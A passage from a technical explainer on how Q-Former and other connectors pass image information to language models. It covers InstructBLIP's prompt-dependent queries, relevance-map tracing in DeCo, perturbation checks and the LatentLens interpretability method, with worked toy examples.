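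The scores also don't establish that the queries gathered different parts of the image. The instruction might instead make the visual tokens a better soft prompt. Some of the templates contain words such as "short" or "briefly", and a Q-Former that receives them could produce vectors that push the language model towards a short answer, regardless of the image. Either effect would raise the scores, and the ablation can't separate them.

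### Two questions about the same picture

The toy example of the dog, the ball and the grass shows what changes for someone inspecting the model. The three patches have the same keys and values as before, and query A starts as (1, 0). Suppose self-attention with the text turns A into (2, 4) when the question is "What colour is the ball?" and into (−2, 2) when it is "What is the dog standing on?" These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

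| Question | Weight on dog's face | Weight on ball | Weight on grass | Output of query A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | (6.83, 2.63) |
| What colour is the ball? | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | (1.28, 8.08) |
| What is the dog standing on? | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.879 | (1.78, 2.95) |

The picture and all the trained weights are the same in each row. A researcher who tried only the question about the ball might call A "the ball query", but the result for the next question would show that label to be wrong. The researcher also couldn't conclude from the last row that the system had missed the dog's face, because the queries might well have extracted it if the question had been about the dog.

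In BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, a finding about an image's query outputs holds for every question about that image. InstructBLIP's query outputs also depend on the prompt, so a finding about them holds for one image with one prompt, and any report of it has to include the exact prompt.

One would have to measure how far a real InstructBLIP's outputs move between two questions. Experiments on other kinds of text-conditioned module suggest that the effect can be large. In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the layers of a frozen image encoder and used the result to find other pictures containing the same small object. With the object's description as the prompt, the top match was correct 96% of the time, against 44% for the unmodified encoder. Prompting with the name of a wrong object lowered accuracy by 48.3 points, nearly all of the gain.

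Balaji, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization*, built a module that compresses an image into at most 32 vectors chosen to suit the question. They tested it on Winoground, where a model must match two captions made of the same words to the right pictures. Replacing the real caption with a fixed text lowered image accuracy from 24.75% to 15.25%. The plain encoder, with no text, scored 19.75%, so an unsuitable prompt was worse than none. But the module did keep some details that its prompt didn't mention. Given only a category such as "mug", it told similar objects apart better than a standard encoder without text.

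Mixing text into the queries creates another problem for inspection, because some of what InstructBLIP's query outputs contain about a particular input may come from the question, whereas in BLIP-2 it all came from the image. Suppose a researcher trains a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the query outputs whether the picture contains a ball. If the prompt mentions a ball, the probe may be detecting the word. A simple check is to ask about a ball in pictures that don't have one and see whether the probe still predicts one.

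*Bottlenecked semantic compression by representation reconstruction* (2026) points out that a prompt-dependent selection must be recomputed whenever the prompt changes, while an image-only representation can serve a whole conversation. *ReMem* (2026) notes that compressing for one question irreversibly loses information that later questions may need, and it lists the Q-Former among such methods. That is true of InstructBLIP's Q-Former but not of BLIP-2's, which never receives the user's question. Even InstructBLIP can avoid the loss if the software stores the encoder's vectors and reruns only the Q-Former for each new question, instead of reusing the old query outputs. *SparseVILA* (2025) reports that performance declines rapidly over successive turns with a different technique, which permanently deletes visual tokens that seem irrelevant to the current question.

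### The prompt acts in two places

Because the prompt $p$ appears twice in InstructBLIP's formula, rewording it changes the text that the language model processes and can also change the visual tokens that come before that text. A developer who adds "Answer in one word" to control the answer format may also alter which visual information reaches the language model. In BLIP-2 or MiniGPT-4, the same addition could affect only how the language model uses that information.

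Users can steer extraction through the prompt without training anything. *Question-Instructed Visual Descriptions for Zero-Shot Video Question Answering* (2024) keeps every part of InstructBLIP frozen and prompts it for descriptions of video frames that are relevant to a particular question. A separate reasoning module then answers the question from these descriptions. Because the prompt reaches both the Q-Former and the language model, users can't tell from a more relevant description which of the two was responsible.

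A developer can separate the two effects by giving the Q-Former and the language model different text. The documentation for Hugging Face's widely used implementation of *InstructBLIP* lists a separate text input for each, although both normally come from the same prompt. The function that returns an image's features also accepts the Q-Former's text.

If a paraphrase of "What is the dog standing on?" turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the developer can give the paraphrase to only the Q-Former, then to only the language model, with the other component receiving the original question each time. If the answer is wrong only in the first case, the visual tokens are the likely cause. The developer could also send the Q-Former the question about the ball and the language model the one about the dog. A correct answer would suggest that the query outputs still contained information about what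 was under the dog, provided the language model could not easily have guessed it. Dogs often stand on grass, so an image of a dog on a pool table would make a better test.

A wrong answer would be harder to interpret. Dai and colleagues trained the system with the same instruction given to the Q-Former and the language model, so it might fail on a mismatched pair just because the pairing is unfamiliar.

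### Which layers of the Q-Former matter

If the question acts through self-attention, those layers may matter most when InstructBLIP learns a new task. Kim, Lee and colleagues investigated this in *Towards Efficient Visual-Language Alignment of the Q-Former for Visual Reasoning Tasks* (2024), using ScienceQA and IconQA, neither of which was in InstructBLIP's training data. They added LoRA matrices to the Q-Former and kept the language model frozen. This matched or beat training the whole Q-Former, with less than 2% as many trainable weights.

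They also added LoRA to one type of layer at a time. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, over the four LoRA ranks they tried.

| Where LoRA was added | ScienceQA, FlanT5-XL | ScienceQA, Vicuna-7B | IconQA, FlanT5-XL | IconQA, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 86.02 | 83.19 | 72.55 | 71.74 |
| Cross-attention | 86.32 | 83.29 | 73.92 | 73.39 |
| Feed-forward | 85.87 | 83.74 | 72.40 | 72.50 |
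| All three | 86.61 | 85.18 | 73.31 | 73.92 |
| All three and the language model | 88.35 | 87.11 | 73.34 | 73.05 |

The last row matters to anyone who wants to keep the text-only guarantee, because applying LoRA to the language model removes it. Doing so raised scores by 1.7 to 1.9 points on ScienceQA, whose questions include a lot of text. On IconQA, it did not improve the score with FlanT5-XL and lowered it by 0.9 points with Vicuna.

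Kim and colleagues measured the importance of each layer with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that redistributes the trainable weights during training. Each added matrix starts with rank 12, so it can change its layer in 12 independent directions. AdaLoRA then removes the directions that seem to matter least for the loss, down to a target rank of 8. On IconQA, most of the remaining rank was in the self-attention layers. On ScienceQA, it was distributed more evenly, with a larger share in the feed-forward layers.

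Kim and colleagues attribute this to self-attention, which lets the queries draw on the question and extract what is relevant to it. Two of their own results cast doubt on that explanation. Rank was also concentrated in self-attention on Flickr30k, where the instruction is always to write a caption. The queries have no changing question to adapt to there, so the self-attention layers may matter because they let the 32 queries exchange information with each other. On IconQA, adding LoRA only to cross-attention scored higher than adding it only to self-attention, by 1.4 points with FlanT5-XL and 1.7 with Vicuna.

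These measurements also concern what changed during fine-tuning, and a layer that the answers depend on heavily may need little change if it already works well. The scores come from single runs and can be erratic. With FlanT5-XL on ScienceQA, fine-tuning self-attention alone gave scores from 79.57% to 86.02%, depending on the rank. To test whether self-attention lets the question influence what the queries extract from the image, a researcher could block the attention from queries to text in a trained InstructBLIP and measure the effect on both the query outputs and the answers.

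Choraria and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about what kind of vectors the Q-Former learns to produce. They passed the same text through a Q-Former and a language model, then fitted a linear map from the Q-Former's outputs to the language model's vectors. The error was lower when the targets were the outputs of FlanT5's encoder than when they were its input embeddings, both for a Q-Former with BERT's original weights and for one that had been through BLIP-2's first stage. With a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the error was also lower for deeper layers.

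The regressions give a reason to compare the query outputs for a photograph with the language model's intermediate vectors as well as its word embeddings. They used text without images, so they don't show what those outputs resemble.

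## Tracing an answer back through the queries to the image

When a system with a Q-Former writes that a ball is red, the word depends on the visual tokens, which depend on the encoder's vectors for particular patches. In *DeCo*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) built a tool that traces both steps backwards and produces a heat map over the image. They use these maps to argue that a Q-Former loses details that much simpler connectors keep.

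### From a word to a patch

Each attention layer in these networks runs several copies of the attention calculation side by side. Each copy, called a *head*, has its own matrices for queries, keys and values. For every link between two positions in a head, the tool takes two numbers. The attention weight $A$ measures how strongly one position drew on the other. The gradient $\nabla A$ measures how much the score of a chosen word would rise if that weight rose slightly. The tool multiplies them, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

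$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^{+}$$

A link gets a high value only if the network used it and using it more would have made the word more likely. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) gives the same reason for weighting attention by gradients in a similar method.

Suppose the word is "red", the Q-Former has produced two query outputs, A and B, and one layer of the language model has two heads. The numbers are invented.

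| | Link to A | Link to B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, weight × gradient | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.60 |
| Head 2, weight × gradient | 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28, set to 0 | 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20 |
| Relevance (average of the products) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Average weight alone | 0.45 | 0.35 |

A receives more attention than B, but B gets the higher relevance because most of the attention to A is in head 2, where more attention to A would have made "red" less likely.

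Information can also reach a word by a detour through other positions. The tool therefore keeps a running map $R$, which starts as the identity matrix (each position is relevant only to itself), and updates it at every layer:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The second term adds the relevance that B has for "red" indirectly, through earlier text positions. If an earlier position has a relevance of 0.5 for "red" in this layer, and B already has a relevance of 0.2 for that position, the layer adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to B's relevance for "red".

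Applied to the language model, this procedure gives a text-to-query map. Applied to the Q-Former, it gives a query-to-patch map. Their product is the text-to-patch map. With invented values for the dog's face, the ball and the grass, in that order:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.07 & 0.215 & 0.165 \end{pmatrix}$$

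The ball's value is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.215, nearly all of it through B. The grass comes second because B drew on it too. The map shows which patches mattered for "red", but not what the queries took from them, such as colour or shape.

Yao and colleagues make a map for a whole sentence by averaging the maps of its words. They supply the sentence, a correct description, so that every model has the same target. The map for "purple and red" may therefore be for words the model would never have written. The map also stops at the encoder's output, where self-attention has already mixed information between patches, so it marks places in the image only roughly.

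### The remote control with purple and red buttons

Yao and colleagues trained several models that differ only in the connector. Each combines a CLIP encoder, which produces 576 patch vectors (a 24 by 24 grid), with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model. One connector, which they call linear although it has two layers, processes each patch separately and passes on all 576 vectors. A Q-Former reduces them to 64. Average pooling also produces 64, by averaging each three-by-three block of patches and converting the result with a small network.

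In a photograph of zebras, the maps of different queries cover whole animals, body parts, stripes or the distant background. For a photograph of several remote controls, the supplied description mentions one with purple and red buttons. The text-to-patch maps of the per-patch and pooling models highlight that remote, but the Q-Former model's map highlights the wrong area. Yao and colleagues report that the Q-Former's query maps have lost the "purple and red" detail. Many of its queries also have nearly the same map. For example, two of them cover the bottom-right panel of the same remote.

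Only the Q-Former's query-to-patch map is measured. For the per-patch connector, Yao and colleagues assign each token to its own patch, and for pooling they divide each token equally among its nine patches. Both rules describe the connectors correctly, but the grid in the pooling illustration follows from the connector's design and isn't a finding about the trained model.

Two queries with the same map can contain different information, because the maps average over heads and each head extracts something different. In *Slot-VLM*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024) plotted each head's map separately for BLIP-2's own Q-Former, using two images. A single query focused on different regions in different heads, and they found no obvious evidence that the 32 queries had learned separate meanings.

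Ordinary cross-attention does little to make the queries specialize. Each query's weights are normalized independently to sum to one over the patches, so any number of queries can draw on the same patch. Xu and colleagues instead used *slot attention*, which normalizes the weights over the queries, so the queries compete for each patch. In their illustrations, the resulting vectors correspond more clearly to separate objects.

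The DeCo paper includes one picture that the Q-Former handles well, of an orange Nissan pick-up truck in traffic, and another failure, involving a boy's red and white tennis shoes. A few selected pictures can establish that such failures happen, but not how often.

### Checking a map by changing the input

A relevance map comes from an unaltered network. The gradient estimates the effect of a tiny change in attention, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing something.

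Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, measured that difference in LLaVA-1.5, a model with a per-patch connector. In each test, they replaced about 8% of the visual tokens with an average token and asked the model to draw a box around an object. They replaced either the tokens under the object, the tokens with the highest scores from Integrated Gradients (another gradient-based method), or random tokens.

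| Tokens replaced | Localization score | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% |
| Random | 35.1% | 56.6% |
| Highest gradient scores | 15.8% | 44.0% |
| Under the object | 5.9% | 19.4% |

The gradient scores found tokens that mattered, but looking up the object's position found more important ones. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) had already found the same ordering in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. When they replaced an object's tokens and the adjacent ones, about 33 of 576, the object disappeared from 72% of the descriptions that had correctly mentioned it.

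Yao and colleagues' method differs from Integrated Gradients and might do better, but they compare it with raw attention only visually. In their example, attention from the language model's last layer highlights an irrelevant patch of sky, while their method highlights more plausible areas. However, a map can look plausible because it highlights the object named in the sentence, even if the model used something else.

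*Saliency-R1* (2026) uses a stricter check, which deletes the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how quickly the model's own response becomes less likely. It then adds the pixels back to a blank canvas and measures how quickly the response's likelihood recovers. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) masks one patch of a medical image at a time, with 256 runs per image, and adds two tests of whether the heat map overlaps the right region. Every vision-language model in that audit failed at least one of the three tests, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all.

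A concentrated attention map doesn't indicate a correct answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated attention was and whether the answer was right. The model did need the patches it attended to, though, since masking the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points.

For the remote control, the obvious test is to recolour the buttons green and run the model again. If the 64 query outputs stay the same, the Q-Former has lost the colour. If they change but the description doesn't, the colour reached the language model, which failed to use it. The relevance maps can't distinguish these two cases, and the difference matters when deciding which part to retrain.

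### Is "double abstraction" the reason?

Yao and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call double abstraction. In their account, the Q-Former first reduces the patches to concepts such as objects and attributes, and the language model then has to extract what it needs from those concepts. They expect this to lose detail and make training harder. But it isn't clear that a Q-Former has to lose detail, or that it loses detail by forming concepts.

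The benchmark comparison uses 144 compressed tokens, while the maps use 64. The scores date from 2024. In RefCOCO the model must locate a described object, in POPE it must say whether an object is present, and in TextVQA it must read text in the image.

| | Per-patch, 576 tokens | Average pooling, 144 | Q-Former, 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 46.9 | 43.4 | 15.1 |
| POPE | 86.8 | 85.9 | 79.0 |
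| VQAv2 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 65.6 |
| GQA | 56.5 | 54.1 | 48.6 |
| TextVQA | 58.4 | 56.2 | 50.7 |
| VizWiz | 50.2 | 49.7 | 51.2 |

The Q-Former is far behind on questions whose answer is a position, and 8.4 points behind pooling on general questions about photographs, but it has the best score of the three on VizWiz. This suggests it mainly loses location information. A connector could scramble locations without forming any concepts, so this loss isn't evidence of abstraction.

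The Q-Former in this comparison also differs from BLIP-2's. It has two layers instead of twelve, and only one has cross-attention. Yao and colleagues initialized it with BLIP-2's trained weights, but BLIP-2 has 32 queries, so at least 112 of the 144 here must have been new. They trained it on 558,000 image-text pairs with the language model frozen, then on 665,000 instruction examples while LoRA changed the language model too. BLIP-2 was trained on 129 million images. They also never trained the shortened module as a whole on the three tasks of BLIP-2's first stage, and BLIP-2 scored much lower without that stage.

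So the DeCo results may reflect an undertrained Q-Former. Yao and colleagues come close to accepting this when they say their method's advantage applies when data and computing power are limited, and cite evidence that the choice of connector matters little when training resources are abundant. They also warn that pooling could erase fine detail at very high compression, where each block covers many patches.

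Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Space*, tested the Q-Former from BLIP-2's first stage, without a language model. They gave it an image and a phrase describing one object, and trained a single linear layer to predict the object's bounding box from the 32 query outputs. On RefCOCOg, a dataset related to RefCOCO, the score was 30.3% with the Q-Former frozen and 71.7% when they trained it together with the linear layer. For InstructBLIP's Q-Former, the scores were 19.9% frozen and 69.3% trained. Replacing the linear layer with a four-layer probe raised both frozen scores to only 34.5%, and outputs from earlier layers of the Q-Former did no better than those from the last.

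The frozen and trained versions both output 32 vectors, so 32 vectors have room for an object's location, and BLIP-2's first stage had not put it there in a form that is easy to read. This is strong evidence that the architecture alone isn't to blame. But the Q-Former received the phrase, so the trained version could search for one object and ignore the rest. BLIP-2's query outputs don't depend on the question, so they would have to contain the location of anything a user might ask about, and the experiment doesn't show that 32 vectors can do that.

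Adding queries has helped little in experiments with modest training. *Honeybee* (2023) compares a query transformer with a convolutional connector, which combines neighbouring patches, on six spatial tasks. When the number of outputs rose from 144 to 256, the query transformer's average score rose from 43.9 to 45.6, and the convolutional connector's rose from 53.5 to 56.3.

In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept both the encoder and the language model frozen, as in BLIP-2, and trained each connector only on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. On a measure of how closely captions match human ones, a query transformer with 32 queries scored 0.263, one with 64 queries scored 0.194, and a two-layer per-patch connector scored 0.469. Given a picture of a guitar on a bed, the model with 64 queries described a wooden desk with a computer. The query transformer seems to have done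 worse because it has more to learn than a per-patch connector, which doesn't have to learn the arrangement of the image, and a few million captions don't teach it enough. A shortage of queries is a less likely cause, since doubling them lowered the score.

### Vectors before and after the connector

Benchmarks measure a connector only through the language model's answers. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the vectors before and after the connector in three models. Of these, only Idefics2 has a query transformer, which resembles Flamingo's more than BLIP-2's.

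| | LLaVA | Idefics2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Per-patch network | Query transformer | Network that merges groups of four patches |
| Vectors before and after | 576, 576 | 576, 64 | 576, 144 |
| Neighbour overlap, bird photographs | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Bird retrieval before and after | 21.8%, 17.2% | 30.8%, 25.3% | 11.7%, 26.4% |
| Reconstruction error, COCO | 0.087 | 0.796 | 1.069 |

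The *neighbour-overlap ratio* compares which images are close to each other. For an image $x$, let $N_{\text{before}}$ be the $k$ images with the most similar encoder vectors and $N_{\text{after}}$ the $k$ images with the most similar connector outputs. The ratio is the share of images that appear in both sets:

$$\text{overlap}(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

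If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, the ratio is 0.67. On three sets of general photographs, the average was around 0.5 for LLaVA and Idefics2, with a maximum of 0.62, and around 0.1 for Qwen2.5-VL.

A connector can rearrange images without losing anything, although Li, Tang and colleagues treat a low ratio as a loss of geometric information. Suppose three images have the vectors a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 2), so the nearest neighbour of a is b. A connector that multiplies the first number by ten moves b to (10, 0), which makes c the nearest. The overlap for a is then zero, but dividing the first number by ten recovers the original vectors exactly. A connector might also lose information without changing any neighbours, for example by dropping the colour of a few buttons from every image.

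In Qwen2.5-VL, the connector rearranged the encoder's vectors in a useful way. The model had by far the lowest overlap, but a matching bird was more than twice as likely to appear among the five nearest photographs after the connector as before it. The connector receives the picture only through the encoder's vectors, so it can't have added information about the birds. It must have increased the effect of existing differences on the distances. In the other two models, retrieval got worse by roughly a fifth.

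The ratio is also a poor measure of how much location information is lost, because Li, Tang and colleagues averaged all of an image's vectors into one before computing it. That average does not depend on the vectors' order.

Their other measure does work for individual patches. They trained a separate network to reconstruct each of the encoder's vectors from the connector's outputs and recorded the squared error for every patch. When LLaVA misread the fifth number in a photograph as 18, patches showing the correct digit, an 8, were among the ten with the highest error. On a set of VizWiz questions with marked answer regions, LLaVA tended to be less accurate when the error inside the region was higher, while Idefics2 tended to be less accurate when the error was higher anywhere in the image. One would expect the Idefics2 result if a query transformer spreads the information from each place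 over many outputs, but cluttered pictures may also be harder both to reconstruct and to answer questions about.

The reconstruction errors can't be used to rank the three connectors. LLaVA's reconstruction network was a small per-patch network, while the other two models needed large transformers because their connectors change the number of vectors. When the researchers tried a transformer on LLaVA with the same connector, the error on VizWiz images rose from 0.050 to 0.237. They also scaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation, so a network that always guessed the average would have an error of about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's error was 1.069 on all five datasets, which suggests that its reconstruction network learned almost nothing. The researchers acknowledge that a high error may come from the reconstruction network rather than the connector.

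### Tokens without places

In BLIP-2, the language model receives all its information about the image through 32 query outputs. A researcher can replace each output in turn in 32 runs, or every pair in 496. With 576 image tokens, replacing every pair would take 165,600 runs. The small number of outputs also makes it easier to find where a detail such as the colour of a ball is encoded, since there are only 32 vectors to search.

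With a Q-Former, a researcher doesn't know which tokens to inspect first. In LLaVA, the tokens are in the same order as the image patches, so a researcher can mark the ball in the picture and look up its tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used this to copy an object's tokens into the surrounding positions, and the box that the model drew grew to match. When they shuffled the tokens within the object, the smaller LLaVA's localization score stayed at 35.3%. Shuffling all the image's tokens reduced it to 1.9%. These experiments have no equivalent for a Q-Former, because its query outputs don't belong to particular parts of the picture.

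Tokens don't correspond perfectly to image locations in per-patch models either. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the order of three objects from the objects' own tokens. The probes gave the same answers when applied to background tokens, in strips aligned with the objects. Amplifying this signal in all of the image's tokens corrected up to 55% of the models' wrong answers about spatial relations in natural photographs. A per-patch connector can also make location harder to read. With Shen and colleagues' connector, which keeps one output per patch, the score on a test of spatial relations fell from 76.1% on the original features to 65.5% on the adapted ones.

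Still, Cui and colleagues could notice that information had spread into the background only because they knew which tokens were background. With a Q-Former, a researcher has to find the relevant outputs by experiment, for example by recolouring the ball, recording which of the 32 vectors change, and copying those into the run with the original picture. A researcher could also start with methods for reading visual tokens as words.

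## LatentLens: reading visual tokens in the language model's own terms

A researcher can describe a visual token in words by comparing it with vectors whose words are known and reporting the words of the closest ones. Interpretability researchers call this kind of method a *lens*. Two older lenses use vectors from the language model's vocabulary. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, ICML 2026) instead uses vectors from sentences that the language model has processed.

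### Three lenses

The *nearest-embedding lens* compares the visual token with the language model's token embeddings, as Lester and colleagues did with their soft prompts.

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the other end of the model. Each layer $l$ adds an update $F_l$ to the vector $h_l$ at a position. After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the result and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which gives every vocabulary entry a score for coming next. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, describe the logit lens as setting all the remaining updates to zero:

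$$\text{model: } W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L} F_i(h_i)\Big) \qquad \text{logit lens: } W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l)$$

The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $l$. Because it predicts the next word, it may show what would follow a visual token instead of what the token represents. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top words.

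For LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, through the language model. They stored the vectors of individual words at eight layers, with up to 20 contexts for each vocabulary entry at each layer. They then scored a visual token $h$ against every stored vector $r$ by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

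$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}$$

LatentLens returns the five highest-scoring words and the sentences they came from. The stored vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" can contain information about the tower and the gold, because the model has already processed those words when it reaches "clocks".

Here is an example with invented numbers. The visual token for the patch with the red ball is $h = (1, 2, 2)$, which has length 3.

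| Lens | Candidate | Known vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest embedding | "ball" | (2, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Nearest embedding | "igh" (a word fragment) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.67 |
| Logit lens | "ball" | (1, 1, 1) | 5 |
| Logit lens | "rolling" | (0, 1, 3) | 8 |
| LatentLens | "ball" in "dog with a red ball" | (1, 2, 1) | 0.95 |
| LatentLens | "ball" in "dancers at a ball" | (2, −1, 1) | 0.27 |

The first LatentLens score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (3 × √6) = 7 / 7.35 = 0.95. The logit-lens scores are plain dot products, and the example leaves out the rescaling. The nearest-embedding lens has one vector for "ball", whichever kind of ball it is, and here a meaningless fragment scores higher. The logit lens returns a plausible next word, much as it did with a real picture of printed text, where it returned "potato" for a patch for which LatentLens returned "couch".

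The stored vectors take up about 26 GB for each language model. A random 1% of them works nearly as well. In a test on three models, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable with the 1% sample, compared with 72% with the full set.

### Nine models and a judge

Krojer and colleagues trained nine vision-language models, pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They froze the language model and the encoder and trained only a three-layer per-patch connector on detailed image captions. DINOv2 is a useful test case because its training used images without any text. They also applied the lenses to six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL.

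For each of the nine models, GPT-5 judged the words that each lens returned for 100 patches sampled from 100 images. It received each image with a red box around the patch and its neighbours. It counted a token as interpretable if at least one of the five words named or was conceptually related to something in the box, or named something elsewhere in the image. To keep the comparison fair, it received only the single words from LatentLens, not the sentences.

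The researchers checked the judge against their own annotations of 1,020 cases. The two agreed 84.4% of the time, but some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = 0.68$$

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%, so the judge achieved roughly two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. This level of agreement is good enough to compare lenses whose results differ by tens of points, but it is weaker evidence on whether the criterion itself is too generous.

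### How much of the 68% is meaningful

Averaged over all 15 models and the layers tested, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for the nearest-embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. The older lenses' results also varied more across the nine trained models. With LLaMA3 and DINOv2, for example, the logit lens averaged 7.2% and LatentLens 77.4%. Among the existing models, LatentLens's results ranged from 33–35% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B to 86% for Molmo-7B-D.

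A lens returns words for any vector, even a meaningless one, so the 68% needs a baseline. Two of Krojer and colleagues' additional experiments help here. When they applied LatentLens to a connector after only 100 training steps, the judge accepted 12% of its tokens. They also retrained the OLMo and CLIP model in several ways:

| Version of the OLMo and CLIP model | Interpretable tokens | Top-five words shared with the standard version |
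|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| Captions cut to one sentence | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model also trained | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" | 38.1% | 0.0 |

In the last version, the model learned only to predict whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the picture. The judge still accepted only a few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A score of 38% can therefore mean very little, and the two large existing models score no higher. The standard version's 72% is well above either baseline.

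Some of LatentLens's lead over the older lenses probably comes from its candidate words, which are all taken from descriptions of photographs. The older lenses use the full vocabulary, which also contains punctuation, word fragments and pieces of computer code. Limiting them to words that occur in Visual Genome would make the comparison fairer.

In the seed experiment, two training runs that differed only in their random seed shared just half of their top five words, although the words they didn't share were usually similar in meaning. A description of a particular token, such as "gold clocks", therefore applies to one trained connector and has to be redone if the connector is retrained.

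### Input tokens that resemble the middle layers

LatentLens can match a visual token with a text vector from any of the eight stored layers. In the model that combines OLMo with SigLIP, most of the closest matches for visual tokens at the language model's input came from layer 8, not from the earliest layers as one might expect. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was in. Krojer and colleagues call this the *Mid-Layer Leap* and also found it in all six existing models.

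Their explanation is that a word's embedding contains no context, and the language model needs several layers to add it. The image encoder mixes information between patches, so a visual token already contains context when it reaches the language model. This would also explain why the nearest-embedding lens does badly, since it compares visual tokens that contain context with word embeddings that contain none.

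The visual tokens also change little on their way through the model. Their cosine similarity to their own starting vectors often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for text it often drops below 0.4 by layer 4. Length alone could produce much of this difference, because visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors. Suppose a text vector has length 10, a visual token has length 100, and four layers make two updates each. If every update has length 10 and is at right angles to everything before it, the similarities to the starting vectors are

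$$\text{text: } \frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 8 \cdot 10^2}} = 0.33 \qquad \text{visual: } \frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 8 \cdot 10^2}} = 0.96$$

This would explain why a visual token keeps its direction, but not why that direction resembles layer 8 in the first place.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* by changing the computation. They found that they could insert visual tokens directly into the middle layers, and that the early layers could even make performance worse. Both groups worked with per-patch connectors. The nearest evidence for Q-Formers is Choraria and colleagues' text-only experiment, which also found a better fit to deeper vectors than to input embeddings.

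### Earlier work on frozen language models

Researchers had wondered for some years why a language model trained only on text can use image vectors. Merullo and colleagues (2023) connected an image encoder to a frozen language model with a single linear map, which ruled out a complicated connector as the full explanation.

Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) used a similar system to look for where visual information turns into words. They examined individual *neurons*, the intermediate values in a feed-forward layer. Each neuron, when active, adds a fixed vector to the position being processed, which can make particular words more likely. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) recounts that they found *multimodal neurons* in the deeper layers that respond to specific visual concepts and affect the caption. They concluded that the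 conversion into text happens in those layers, not the early ones.

LatentLens, by contrast, finds meaningful words at the input. Both results can be true if a visual token starts out resembling a word in context and deeper layers turn that into a prediction of the word. The logit lens, which detects predictions, did work much better in the later layers of most of the models Krojer and colleagues tested.

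Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, studied frozen language models that received images, video or sound. Their main connector was a small transformer with ten learned queries, which made it closer to a Q-Former than the connectors in the other two studies. They found that image and text vectors stayed in separate regions of the language model's space, with different lengths and distributions over the vocabulary, and concluded that the model never fully translates images into text.

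A lens can still give useful readings when visual and text vectors lie in separate regions, because it only ranks the candidates. The closest text vector can have a fitting meaning even if it is far away, and many of Krojer and colleagues' best matches had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.4. In their main comparison, Shukor and Cord averaged all of an input's tokens. The separation into narrow regions was weaker when they took the median over individual tokens.

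They also found that the language model uses many of the same weights for images and text. They selected the most important weights for each dataset and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. Two sets of visual questions had an overlap of 0.69, and one of them had an overlap of 0.67 with a set of sound recordings. Some of this overlap is expected by chance. If each selection keeps 70% of the weights, two random selections overlap by about 0.49 / 0.91 = 0.54. The importance score also depends partly on the size of each weight, which is the same for every input. Their transfer test is better evidence. They removed the weights that seemed unimportant for one kind of input and ran the model on another, and performance dropped only slightly.

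### Reading query outputs
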